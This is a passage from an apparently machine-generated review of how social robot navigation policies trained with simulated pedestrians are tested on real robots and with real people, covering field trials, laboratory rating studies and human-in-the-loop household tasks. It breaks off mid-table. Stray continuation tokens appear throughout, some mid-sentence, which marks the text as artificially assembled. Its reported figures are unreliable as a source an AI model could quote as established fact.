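Suppose that each run has the same probability $p$ of needing an intervention and that the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without an intervention is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

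$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives an upper bound of about 26 per cent per run for the ten runs, and about 4 per cent per encounter for the 70 encounters. The true rates may be far lower, but the trial can't rule out that the robot needs help on one trip in four. At the same level of traffic, 4 per cent per encounter would mean an intervention about every two and a half minutes.

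Seven minutes is a minimum, because the trips averaged more than 50 metres and the robot presumably slowed down at times. A full 20-minute drive with the same traffic and no collisions would include about 200 encounters and lower the upper bound on the collision rate to 1.5 per cent per encounter. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 encounters without a collision, or nearly five hours of driving.

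The encounters weren't fully independent, though. A tour group walking past together counts as many people but is closer to a single event. If the 70 encounters amounted to only 35 independent ones, the bound would double to about 8 per cent.

The building was also fairly empty by the standards of crowd navigation. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot travels 72 metres in a minute, and the strip within two metres of its path covers 288 square metres. Ten people in that area is about one per 28 square metres. The estimate is rough because it treats people as standing still, but the crowds in Trautman's comparison of planners were about three to twenty times as dense.

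The safety driver intervened only when they considered the situation dangerous, so a run still counted as a success if a student stepped aside to let the robot pass. The robot had learned to expect such cooperation, and the trial doesn't show how often the robot relied on it.

### People who made way at Temple University

The effect of people making way is easier to see in a later trial. In *DRL-VO*, Xie and Dames (2023) trained a policy in a simulated copy of a lobby at Temple University, among 34 pedestrians who followed the social force model. They added a force that pushed pedestrians away from the robot more strongly than from each other. The robot then drove around the campus at busy times between classes, without further training.

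| Site and crowd | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor hallway, low density | 131 m | 0.41 m/s |
| Indoor hallway, medium density | 137 m | 0.43 m/s |
| Indoor hallway, high density | 133 m | 0.41 m/s |
| Indoor lobby, high density | 69 m | 0.37 m/s |
| Outdoor hallway, high density | 103 m | 0.43 m/s |

In total, the robot drove about 574 metres in about 23 minutes over these five runs and visited 65 goal points. Xie and Dames report no collisions. They label the crowds low, medium or high without counting people, and they don't mention whether anyone had to intervene.

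The robot did better on campus than its simulator results suggested. In the simulated lobby, it collided on 6 per cent of its trips even with only five pedestrians. At that rate, it would have had about a 2 per cent chance of completing its 65 campus trips without a collision, and those trips were longer on average.

One likely reason is that most of the real people who noticed the robot kept well away from it, as the simulator had modelled with its extra force. Xie and Dames also admit that their simulated pedestrians sometimes bumped into each other, so the simulator may have been unrealistically hard. The robot's top speed of half a metre per second would also have given people plenty of time to move.

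The behavioural realism gap seems to have helped the robot here, because people made way for it. That also makes the policy harder to judge, since the robot has little need to avoid people who are already avoiding it. People may also stop making way once they are used to the robot. Many of the students stopped to watch it, which the simulated pedestrians never did, and the robot coped with that too.

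### Getting stuck and getting lost in larger crowds

The MIT researchers soon found that their 2017 policy had trouble with larger groups. In *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Chen and How (2018) tested the version that had run on the robot, using 500 random simulated scenes for each group size. It never failed with two agents, but it failed in 2 per cent of scenes with four, 9.4 per cent with six and 20.8 per cent with ten. Most failures happened because agents got stuck. With ten agents, this happened in 14.2 per cent of scenes, while 6.6 per cent ended in a collision.

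The policy could take in only its three nearest neighbours. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points to a second weakness, the assumption that neighbours will keep their current velocity for the next moment. This assumption fails more often in a large group, where everyone is constantly adjusting to everyone else.

The replacement policy can handle any number of neighbours. It trained among some agents that didn't cooperate and others that stood still, and it failed in only 4 per cent of the ten-agent scenes. Everett, Chen and How ran it on a robot that moved among pedestrians at walking speed, but they published a video of that test without any counts. The simulator results show an improvement in crowds, but the hardware test doesn't measure whether that improvement carried over to real people.

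In very dense crowds, a robot can get lost as well as freeze. It finds its position by matching laser measurements of walls and corners to a map, and the people around it can hide all of them. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) tackled both problems in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*. To keep the robot moving, they used a policy from their earlier work on groups of robots that avoid each other. They also marked places on the map that had many distinctive corners, where a lost robot could find its position again.

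The robot keeps two estimates of its position, one from its wheels and one from the laser. If the two disagree too much or the laser estimate becomes too uncertain, the robot assumes it is getting lost and heads for one of the marked places. It chooses the place by the number of corners there, the distance to the final goal and how easily it can get through the crowd. If people block the way, it can switch to another place.

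Fan and colleagues tested the system in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport. They counted the robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for ten seconds, and as lost if its estimated position was more than three metres off for ten seconds.

| Method | Corridor: reached goal / frozen / lost | Supermarket: reached goal / frozen / lost | Airport: reached goal / frozen / lost |
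|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | 3% / 65% / 32% | 0% / 82% / 18% | 0% / 84% / 16% |
| Learned policy alone | 20% / 17% / 63% | 4% / 10% / 86% | 24% / 5% / 71% |
| Learned policy with recovery | 61% / 3% / 36% | 68% / 12% / 20% | 62% / 28% / 10% |

The learned policy mostly stopped the freezing, but the robot then kept moving through the crowd until it got lost. Adding the recovery system raised the success rate to between 61 and 68 per cent, so about one run in three still failed. The definition of freezing is crude, because a robot that waits ten seconds to let a queue clear would count as frozen.

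Fan and colleagues ran their real-world test in a canteen at mealtime. They show a sequence of photographs and conclude that the robot neither froze nor got lost. They don't report the number of runs or failures, how dense the crowd was, or whether anyone intervened. Their measure of being lost would also be hard to apply in the canteen, because it compares the robot's estimated position with its true position, which the simulator supplies automatically. The percentages in the table therefore describe only simulated crowds, and the canteen test shows that the system can run on a physical robot.

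### Selected demonstrations

Many papers end with one or two successful real-world runs after a long series of simulator tests. *CrowdMove* (2018) reports that its robot always avoided pedestrians in a canteen, a food market and a street, even though many of them were curious and deliberately blocked its way. This is useful evidence about how people behave, because few simulated training crowds include anyone who deliberately blocks the robot. But the paper doesn't count these attempts, so it is hard to judge how reliably the robot avoided people.

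*NavIsaacLab*, the 2026 simulator, moves its pedestrians joint by joint so that they walk more like real people. Its developers tested the trained policy on a wheeled robot at two sites without further tuning. On the first run, the robot drove from outdoors into a teaching building along a busy school corridor. When someone came the other way, it moved slightly to the left, leaving enough room for that person and for another approaching on the other side. On the second run, it drove a loop through a crowded lobby. When two people came towards it while an obstacle blocked its right, it went through a gap ahead on the left.

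The paper does not report the total number of runs, crowd density, failures or interventions for either site. The developers conclude that the simulator's realism makes direct transfer to a physical robot possible. The two runs show that transfer is possible, but not that realistic simulated pedestrians were the reason, because no robot trained with simpler ones drove the same routes.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, address people who don't give way. Each of their simulated pedestrians has its own probability of reacting to the robot, and the average falls from 0.8 towards zero as the robot improves. In tests with 20 pedestrians, lowering the average from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the policy's success rate from 99 to 94 per cent, and that of a robot controlled by ORCA from 97 to 78 per cent.

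The obvious test of this training is a trial among real passers-by, but Shen and colleagues illustrate just one run through an exhibition venue, which ended without a collision. They write that the run shows the system can work with real sensors but doesn't establish that it is better than other methods, and that quantitative field studies are still needed.

A single good run is very weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds. If a robot succeeds one time in five and its developers film ten attempts, they have an 89 per cent chance of filming at least one success. Nothing in these papers suggests that the developers discarded bad runs, but unless they report every attempt, readers can't tell a robot that nearly always succeeds from one that seldom does.

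### Twenty scripted encounters

Of the 2026 real-robot tests covered here, only the one by Wang and colleagues, who trained their policy on walking-tour videos, reports a success rate. They compared three ways of controlling a four-legged robot carrying a depth camera and a laser scanner, in one indoor and one outdoor scene, with the goal 8 to 10 metres away. This was a staged comparison rather than a field trial, because the people followed a script with five kinds of encounter. Each method faced every encounter twice in each scene.

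| Method | Indoor successes | Outdoor successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with replayed pedestrians | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| Policy trained with Trajectron++ pedestrians | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| MPPI, a standard planner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 20 |

The standard planner treated each person as an obstacle at their current position and ignored their velocity. It often reacted only when a walker had almost reached the robot. Both learned policies used people's speeds, so the robot could slow down or move aside before their paths crossed.

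The replay policy's one failure happened indoors, where the robot was limited to 0.5 metres per second and couldn't get out of an approaching person's way in time. The policy had trained in a simulator built from videos of real people, but it had driven there at an average of 1.28 metres per second, so it had practised an escape that the physical robot was too slow to carry out.

With 20 trials per method, the replay policy's lead over the standard planner is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the Trajectron++ policy is less certain, because a gap at least this large in favour of replay would occur about one time in eleven even if the two policies were equally good. The replay policy failed once in its 20 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent, by a calculation like the one for the MIT trial. Because each encounter was repeated, the trials cover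 less variety than 20 separate meetings with strangers would.

Wang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot reached its goal, hit no fixed obstacle and never came within 0.3 metres of a person. This is stricter than requiring no contact, but it still allows the robot well within Hall's intimate distance, which extends to 0.45 metres. All three methods ran with the same collision monitor, so the success rates measure the policy and the monitor together. Wang and colleagues don't report how many people took part in each encounter or whether anyone had to intervene.

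The following table sets out what each paper reports about its real-world test.

| Test | Site | Runs | Crowd | Failures | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Everett and colleagues | MIT building | 10 | 10.2 people per minute within 2 m | No count | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Canteen | Not given | "Heavy", no count | Not given | Not given |
| Xie and Dames | Three campus sites | 5 | Low to high, no count | No collisions | Not given |
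| *NavIsaacLab* | School corridor and lobby | 2 shown, total not given | Busy, no count | Not given | Not given |
| Shen and colleagues | Exhibition venue | 1 shown, total not given | Not given | None in the run shown | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues | One indoor and one outdoor scene | 20 with the replay policy | Scripted, no count | 1 | Not given |

Operator interventions are the most serious omission. If an operator stops the robot just before it touches someone, the run ends without a collision and can count as safe in a paper that reports only collisions. Two robots with the same collision record may have needed very different amounts of intervention.

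## Laboratory trials and how people rate the robot

In a laboratory trial, researchers can count every run and question people straight afterwards. In a field trial, a passer-by who steps around a robot is usually gone before anyone can ask how the encounter felt. Laboratory researchers can also stage situations that might occur only occasionally in a field trial, such as a robot and a person meeting at a blind corner, and repeat them with different policies.

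### What researchers can control

To compare two policies fairly, researchers give both the same route and ask participants to move the same way each time. They randomise the order because people get used to a robot, and the tenth encounter may feel calmer than the first whichever policy is running. They also avoid telling participants which policy is running, since people who know which one is new may rate it more generously. After each run, participants fill in a questionnaire, typically rating their agreement with a set of statements on a five-point or seven-point scale.

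It helps if the same people rate every policy, because some people give all robots high marks and others give all robots low ones. Suppose $n$ people rate two policies, the ratings have a standard deviation of $s$, and $r$ is the correlation between the two ratings from the same person. The standard error of the difference between the two average ratings is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With 24 people, a standard deviation of 1.3 points and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.24 points. A true difference of half a point is then about twice the standard error, roughly the size needed to distinguish it from chance. If each policy had its own group of 24 raters, the correlation would be zero and the standard error would rise to 0.38 points. Researchers would need 60 people in each group to get the same precision.

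### Nine colleagues at a blind corner

*Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study of Performer-MPC with most of these controls. Performer-MPC builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans a short stretch of movement that minimizes a numerical cost, starts to carry it out and soon plans again. Engineers normally write the cost function by hand, with penalties for things like getting too close to an obstacle. Performer-MPC adds a second cost, which a neural network computes from a map of the occupied space around the robot.

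The robot learned its social behaviour from people driving it, and its training involved no simulated people. They drove it about 30 times in each situation, and the network learned a cost function that made the robot's plans resemble their driving. The pilot's method is therefore useful here, but the pilot doesn't test what a robot learns from a simulated crowd.

Xiao and colleagues tested the robot in two situations. In one, the robot and a pedestrian approached a blind corner from opposite sides, and in the other, a person stood in the robot's way. They compared Performer-MPC with regular MPC, which has only the hand-written cost, and with an "explicit policy", in which a similar network directly picks the next point to aim for. For each situation, each policy did ten runs where the drivers had given their demonstrations and ten in a new place, for a total of 120 runs, all on one day in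 June 2022. After each run, the pedestrian and an observer filled in a questionnaire without knowing which policy had controlled the robot.

The table gives the average scores, where 5 is best.

| Policy | Blind corner, familiar place | Blind corner, new place | Person in the way, familiar place | Person in the way, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular MPC | 1.88 | 2.38 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| Explicit policy | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.20 | 4.08 |
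| Performer-MPC | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.39 | 4.10 |

Regular MPC cut the inside of the corner, causing uncomfortable near-collisions, and usually got stuck in front of a person standing in its way. The explicit policy did best at the familiar corner but failed in 20 per cent of its runs at the new one. Performer-MPC scored almost the same at both corners.

The gap between regular MPC and the two learned policies is large, but all the ratings came from nine members of the research team, because Covid-19 restrictions had made it hard to recruit anyone else. Each person filled in about 27 questionnaires on average, so the 240 responses carry much less information than responses from 240 strangers would. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that working with these robots had influenced the raters' views. That experience may also have weakened the blinding, because someone who regularly tests robots could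 probably recognise the policy that cuts corners.

The researchers randomised the order of the policies but couldn't have every person experience every condition. They therefore report averages without significance tests and ask readers to treat the results as pilot findings.

The people who drove the robot for the demonstrations had trained as participants and evaluators in the same scenarios, and the same definitions guided both their driving and the questionnaire. A high score therefore shows that the robot learned what this group considered polite, but people outside the group might judge politeness differently.

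One question, whether "the robot stopped to let me pass", was faulty because the drivers had decided that swinging wide was a better way to take the corner, and Performer-MPC had learned to do the same. At the familiar corner, it scored only 1.75 on this question, while regular MPC scored 2.00 because it did stop, although very close to the person. Without this question, Performer-MPC's score there would rise from 3.88 to 4.23, while regular MPC's would barely change. Xiao and colleagues plan to write future questions that don't assume a particular solution.

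### The same corridor, real and virtual

In *Trajectory planning for a social robot using a hybrid trajectory candidates generation*, Karwowski (2024) ran matching scenarios in a robotics laboratory at Warsaw University of Technology and in a virtual copy of it. The robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot with an arm. In one scenario it had to pass two people who stood talking near its goal. In the other it drove along a narrow corridor while two people walked towards it in single file.

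In the real corridor, Karwowski marked the walkers' paths on the floor with tape and asked them to finish each step on the tick of a metronome set to 60 beats per minute. The virtual walkers had fixed waypoints but planned their movements between waypoints as they went. Karwowski did not script these movements because a slow planner would then have met the walkers at a different point from a fast one. In both settings the robot had to detect people with its own sensors, even though the simulator could have supplied their exact positions.

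The first set of experiments compared six planners that don't learn, so it used simulated people only for testing. Four were standard planners, and two, HaTEB and CoHAN, were designed for use around people. The table shows each planner's median time in seconds.

| Planner | Standing pair, virtual | Standing pair, real | Corridor, virtual | Corridor, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 25.5 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 37.7 |
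| Trajectory Rollout | 26.5 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 47.5 |
| TEB | 29.8 | 31.2 | 32.9 | 38.7 |
| CoHAN | 27.9 | 39.7 | 55.1 | 40.1 |
| HaTEB | 55.7 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 57.5 |
| Elastic Bands | 73.3 | 85.8 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

With the standing pair, the planners ranked by time in nearly the same order in simulation as in reality. The rank correlation between virtual and real times, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83. In the corridor it was 0.37. Trajectory Rollout was the fastest planner in the virtual corridor but only fourth in the real one, while CoHAN went from last to third. Trajectory Rollout's changes of heading also added up to more than five full turns in the real corridor, compared with a little over half a turn in the virtual one.

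The order changed much more when people were moving, but the simulated walkers may not be the cause. Some of these medians may rest on as few as five runs, and all six planners took longer to compute a move on the physical robot than in simulation, some more than twice as long. The virtual walkers could also adjust their routes as they went, while the real ones had to follow a strip of tape in time with a metronome. Because the real people were less free to react than the simulated ones, the experiment can't show how people would normally respond to the robot.

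Karwowski's second set of experiments added several learned policies, including DRL-VO, the policy from the Temple University trial, which was both trained and tested with simulated people. Karwowski used the versions the developers had published, without retraining them, and adjusted them to the TIAGo's sensors, size and limits on movement. This avoids the risk of training a rival method badly, but a policy may do worse on a robot it wasn't trained on. He then tested only the most reliable planners in the real laboratory.

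The thesis aims to reduce human discomfort, which Karwowski calculated from the robot's movements, such as how far it intruded on someone's personal space and whether it headed straight at them. He didn't ask participants how they felt because he thought the earlier user studies behind his formulas made that unnecessary. Calculating the scores makes them easy to repeat, but they measure only the kinds of discomfort that earlier researchers had already quantified.

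The scores also depend on the robot's own sensors, so they leave out anyone the robot fails to detect. Karwowski accepts that external cameras could make the evaluation more robust, but argues that a planner shouldn't be penalized over people the sensors couldn't detect. This is fair to the planner, but the people the robot misses may have the most reason to feel uneasy.

### One planner in Guayaquil and Cardiff

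In *Exploring the Perceptions and Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, Silva, Oliinyk and colleagues (2024) tested one planner on two robots and let participants answer questions in their own words. In Guayaquil, Ecuador, 31 participants met MeseroBot, a locally built waiter robot about a metre tall, and in Cardiff, 23 met a TIAGo.

Silva and colleagues used simulated people to choose a planner, not to train it. They tested several methods in 100 simulated trials each. SA-CADRL, the learned policy from the 2017 MIT trial, had problems such as getting stuck near obstacles and people. Partly for this reason, the trials with real people in Guayaquil and Cardiff instead used a planner from the team's own earlier work, which finds a route by sampling possible paths.

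Participants followed simple scripts in an office and a hallway, such as fetching a cup and stopping to chat while the robot drove past. Both robots moved at 0.22 metres per second, MeseroBot's top speed. Afterwards, the researchers held interviews in Ecuador and used mostly focus groups in Cardiff.

In Ecuador, 21 of the 31 participants described a positive experience, as did 13 of the 23 in Cardiff. Seven people in Ecuador and nine in Cardiff said the robot had affected their personal space and made them uncomfortable. Thirteen in Ecuador and eight in Cardiff found it slow. Many participants felt safe because the robot was slow, but others found its slowness irritating.

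Several people thought the robot seemed indecisive. The planner produced straight segments with sharp turns between them, so the robot would stop, turn and set off again. One participant in the hallway in Ecuador worried about personal space because the robot seemed unsure where to go. In Cardiff, someone complained that the robot noticed people only at the last moment. Silva and colleagues report that the people-tracking software was slow to detect anyone new, so the planner may not have caused the late reactions.

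A comparison of the two countries is much less certain because the robots looked different, the office in Cardiff was smaller, and people in a focus group hear one another's answers. Silva and colleagues suggest that the extra space in Ecuador may have made participants more confident about stepping out of the way. They also note that most participants were students and researchers who happened to be nearby, and that many had a technical background.

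### Why discomfort is hard to measure

Silva's interviews show that several things besides the robot's path can influence its rating. Both robots carried a laptop on top, and some participants were afraid it would fall off. MeseroBot wobbled when it braked. A few people in Cardiff found TIAGo's partly human face creepy. If a robot running a simulator-trained policy got a poor rating under these conditions, the policy might have little to do with it.

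Asking several questions doesn't solve this problem. In the Performer-MPC pilot, raters gave very similar answers to three general questions about social norms, comfort and overall quality. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for the blind corner and 0.99 in the analysis of the other scenario. The questions therefore measured much the same thing, but it may not have been discomfort, since raters who simply liked or disliked a run could have answered just as consistently.

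A questionnaire at the end of a run also combines good and bad moments into a single score, which doesn't show the developer what to fix. For example, a robot may behave well for twenty seconds and then lurch towards someone's feet. In *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024) collected individual incidents instead. Their 12 participants reported 139 cases of inappropriate behaviour, or nearly 12 each. Such reports are easier to act on than an average score, but people looking for bad behaviour may notice more of it than they otherwise would.

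People also need different things from a robot. Hospital staff in a hurry, for example, may mind a slow robot much more than museum visitors do. After interviewing robot experts, Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024), in *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, recommend that developers first make sure a robot is safe and then choose the measures that matter most for its intended use. This makes sense for a developer with one product, but it makes results from different studies harder to compare, which is one reason published guidelines recommend shared scenarios and validated questionnaires.

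### The same pass from above and from close by

Developers usually watch a simulated crowd from above, and many studies ask people to rate videos filmed from that angle. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the viewpoint changes the rating. Twenty-four participants wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a robot pass between two groups of three pedestrians walking towards each other. They saw the scene from above, and through the eyes of the pedestrians nearest to and farthest from the robot. The robot came within 0.95 metres of the near pedestrian and 2.53 metres of the far one.

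The robot followed one of two recorded paths. One came from DWA, a standard planner that was also among Karwowski's six, and the other came from a policy trained in simulation. In a third version, the robot took the policy's path and nodded at the participant on the way. Each participant saw all nine combinations of viewpoint and robot behaviour, in an order the researchers balanced across the group.

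After each pass, participants rated the robot on seven-point scales for "sociability" (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly) and "disturbance" (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird). The table shows the ratings averaged over the three versions of the robot's behaviour.

| Viewpoint | Disturbance | Sociability |
|---|---|---|
| From above | 2.26 | 3.96 |
| Near pedestrian | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| Far pedestrian | 2.23 | 4.22 |

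People found the robot significantly more disturbing from the near position than from above or from far away. They also rated it significantly less sociable from the near position than from the far one, but the difference in sociability between the near position and the view from above could easily be due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that ratings from above don't apply to people who are close to the robot.

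That is right for disturbance, though the difference is only about half a point, and even the ratings from the near pedestrian's view are well below the middle of the scale. Distance seems to matter more than the first-person view. The far pedestrian's view was as immersive as the near one's, yet people found the robot no more disturbing from there than from above. A view from above may therefore be good enough for judging how a robot affects people on the edge of the scene.

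The near pass also shows a weakness in the common simulator measure that counts discomfort only within 0.5 metres. At 0.95 metres, both paths would have scored perfectly on it, although participants in the near position could tell that something was less pleasant.

From the near position, participants rated the learned path more sociable than the DWA path, at 3.50 versus 3.15 on average. Both paths passed at the same distance, but the robot moved over earlier on the learned path. Ratings of disturbance didn't differ significantly. The result slightly favours the simulator-trained policy, but the comparison used only one path from each method, and the robot in the headset couldn't respond to the participant.

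The nod raised the learned path's sociability rating from 3.50 to 4.48 in the near position, but people did not find the robot less disturbing. The robot also slowed to 60 per cent of its normal speed while it nodded, so the slower approach may explain some of the improvement.

Participants who had said beforehand that they felt uneasy about interacting with robots gave lower sociability ratings. This unease accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in those ratings between participants, but had no clear relationship with disturbance. A trial that recruits robot enthusiasts could therefore produce higher sociability ratings than the general public would give.

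### Waiting for the lift

All these ratings assume that researchers know what good behaviour looks like. Developers often model it on people, as the MIT researchers did when they taught their robot to pass on the right. But NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes a case in which people didn't always want a robot to act like a person. The company's delivery robots work in an office building in South Korea, where they have had their own lifts. To prepare them for ordinary lifts, researchers watched how people use lifts, ran an online survey and then invited participants to wait for a lift with a robot. This last step was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly controlled the robot, so it tested behaviour that people might want, not a trained policy.

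Survey respondents often found human-like behaviour intuitive, but they didn't always expect a robot to follow human conventions about where to stand or who goes first. In the study with the robot, participants liked it to wait in a fixed spot, where they could see it and knew what to expect, but they wanted it to move if the situation required. They also expected it to make clear if it was going to go first.

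The researchers then trained a model to pick out acceptable waiting areas, using computer-generated waiting scenes that experts had annotated. In trials with a real robot, people could often tell from its position and movement whether it was going to give way. But when the robot paused for safety or adjusted its direction, some people mistook this for giving way and went ahead.

Social-force and ORCA simulations don't model how pedestrians interpret a robot's pauses, so training in them gives a policy no incentive to avoid ambiguous ones. Such pauses could confuse people at a lift door even if the robot keeps a good distance. NAVER LABS Europe's summary gives no participant numbers, so it is hard to say how common these reactions were.

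### Are laboratory encounters too artificial?

Mavrogiannis and colleagues object that laboratory studies often capture interactions that are unrealistically simple or too specific. The trials above have this problem. People don't normally walk down a corridor in time with a metronome, and a volunteer pretending to fetch a cup has no reason to mind a delay. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) put a social robot in a church. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, their paper on the trial, adds that people in public places often have goals that conflict with the robot's. It also notes that studies described as real-world still mostly take place in controlled settings with participants chosen in advance.

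Laboratory trials are useful because, as Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out, uncontrolled variables can affect the findings of field trials. If a robot in a field trial gets better reactions on Tuesday than on Monday, the cause may be a new policy or a thinner crowd. A laboratory trial can separate these causes. It can also reveal a problem like the one with regular MPC at the blind corner, which a field trial might miss if nobody came round the corner at the wrong moment.

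Laboratory trials can also be less tightly scripted. Mavrogiannis and some of his colleagues had earlier tested a planner with 105 participants, who moved around a room with the robot in groups of three. According to Silva and colleagues, the room was set up as a mock factory, where people and the robot moved between easels. Participants in such a trial have a task and can choose how to get around the robot, while the researchers still control the room, the number of people and the planner. Because the researchers can't repeat a trial exactly, they need more participants to distinguish a real difference between planners from ordinary variation in how people move.

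## Tests in which real people control the avatar

Puig and colleagues built Habitat 3.0, a home simulator with a human-in-the-loop tool that lets a real person control the avatar. They first tested robots with simulated partners on two tasks, following a person and tidying a home. They then had 30 people control the partner in the tidying task.

### Following a person around a home

In the person-following task, a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, starts at least five metres from the avatar in an unfamiliar home. It has to find the avatar, then face it and stay one to two metres away until the run ends after 1,500 steps. The robot has a depth camera on its arm and a detector that registers whether a person is in view. It also always receives the avatar's distance and direction, even through walls, which a real robot could get only if the person carried a tracker.

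Puig and colleagues compared a learned policy with a hand-written rule. When the avatar is more than 1.5 metres away, the rule sends the robot along the shortest path towards it. At closer range, the robot backs away. Only the rule had a map of the home.

| Controller | Found the avatar | Following rate | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule with a map | 100% | 51% | 52% |
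| Learned policy | 97% | 44% | 51% |
| Learned policy without the person detector | 98% | 37% | 64% |
| Learned policy without the arm camera | 94% | 19% | 71% |

The following rate is the share of the available time that the robot spent facing the avatar at the right distance from it. An early collision lowers the rate because contact ends the run.

About half the runs ended with the robot hitting the avatar, whether the policy or the rule was in control. Learning can't be the only problem, since the rule did no better even with a map. One likely cause is that the scripted avatar ignores the robot, so it can turn round in a narrow passage and walk straight towards the robot following it. The robot and the avatar could also move at up to 2.5 metres per second, nearly twice the average walking speed in Helbing and Molnár's pedestrian model, which leaves the robot little time to back away.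 Puig and colleagues don't break the collisions down by cause.

The average following distance does not show this problem. Once the robot had found the avatar, it stayed about 1.7 metres away on average under either controller, well within the target range. The reward contained no separate penalty for a collision, so when the learned policy hit the avatar, it lost only the points it could have earned in the rest of the run.

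A real person would probably notice the robot and step around it. But the 30 participants did only the tidying task, so their results can't confirm this.

### Training with one partner or several

In the tidying task, the robot and the avatar move two objects to their proper places. The robot is given each object's location and destination, but is not told which object the avatar will fetch. Its policy chooses among ready-made skills, such as going to the fridge or picking up an apple. If the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the avatar, the program interrupts the current skill and the policy chooses again. The robot may then back out of a corridor to let the avatar through, or fetch the other object instead.

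Puig and colleagues trained several versions of this robot with different partners. In the simplest version, which they call Learn-Single, the robot and one simulated partner learned the task together. Plan-Pop₃ trained with three scripted partners, one of which was picked at random for each run. Two of them each moved a different object, and the third moved both. The researchers then tested every version with a mixed set of ten partners. Each version had trained with only about a third of them.

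| Partners in training | Success with training partners | Success with the mixed set | Collisions with training partners | Collisions with the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned partner (Learn-Single) | 98.5% | 50.9% | 12% | 25% |
| One scripted partner | 91.2% | 50.4% | 9% | 23% |
| Eight learned partners | 92.2% | 48.5% | 15% | 26% |
| Three scripted partners (Plan-Pop₃) | 77.8% | 71.8% | 12% | 17% |

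Learn-Single's success rate fell by almost half because the robot had learned to always go for one object and leave the other to its partner. This worked perfectly when the partner went for the other object but failed when both went for the same one, so the 50.9 per cent averages very good and very bad pairings. Plan-Pop₃ couldn't rely on such a fixed division of labour, so it did worse in training but lost only six percentage points with the mixed set.

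Adding partners doesn't help if they all behave alike. The eight learned partners started from different random settings but ended up behaving too similarly for the robot to learn much about adapting. Even Plan-Pop₃'s partners differed only in which objects they moved, and Puig and colleagues suggest varying other traits, such as walking speed.

Another experiment shows why success rates should be reported with collision rates. The researchers retrained Plan-Pop₃ without the small moves that let it step forwards or backwards or turn. Its success rate with its training partners rose from 77.8 to 85.7 per cent because it no longer spent time making way, but its collision rate also rose, from 12 to 32 per cent.

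### Thirty people at the keyboard

For the human-in-the-loop test, the 30 participants practised briefly with a keyboard and mouse and then tidied under three conditions: alone, with Learn-Single and with Plan-Pop₃. Each person did ten episodes per condition. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across the group.

They measured the robot's contribution as relative efficiency:

$$\text{relative efficiency} = \frac{\text{steps needed alone}}{\text{steps needed with the robot}} \times 100\%$$

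A team that finishes in half the steps a person needs alone scores 200 per cent. The researchers couldn't ask anyone to do the same episode both with and without the robot, because the person would remember where everything was. They instead used a statistical model to estimate the average number of steps in each condition, allowing for differences between participants and homes.

| Condition | Steps | Relative efficiency | Share of objects the robot moved | Episodes with a collision |
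|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,253 | 100% | – | – |
| With Learn-Single | 937 | 134% | 36% | 12% |
| With Plan-Pop₃ | 1,015 | 123% | 44% | 13% |

Both robots saved people time. Learn-Single cut the number of steps by about 25 per cent and Plan-Pop₃ by about 19 per cent, and neither saving is likely to be due to chance. The difference between the two robots is less certain, with a p-value of 0.053.

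Every episode succeeded, including those with Learn-Single, which had failed about half the time with the mixed set of simulated partners. The robot was the same, so the improvement came from the people. Puig and colleagues observed that participants quickly worked out what the robot was trying to do and changed their plans or moved out of its way. The simulated partners did this much less.

A success rate of 100 per cent is weak evidence that the robot was considerate. If the robot headed for the cup that the participant was about to pick up, the participant could fetch the other object instead, and the episode still counted as a success. About one in eight episodes included a collision, and these counted as successes too. The researchers counted steps, collisions and the objects each partner moved, but not how often people gave way or changed their minds.

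Puig and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated partners can indicate how policies will rank with real people. In both kinds of test, Learn-Single was more efficient and Plan-Pop₃ moved a larger share of the objects. This is weak support, because with only two policies a random guess would get the order right half the time. With simulated partners, Plan-Pop₃'s success rate was about 21 percentage points higher than Learn-Single's, but with real people the two rates were the same.

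### When people make up for the robot

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a larger study on the same simulator, shows how much people can compensate. It had 129 people carry out household instructions, such as clearing the toys before arranging the plants. Some worked with a robot controlled by a large language model. One version, ReAct, used a large model without extra training, and the other used a smaller model fine-tuned on successful examples. For comparison, other participants worked alone or with a second person controlling the robot.

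| Team | Success | Steps | Share of the work the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
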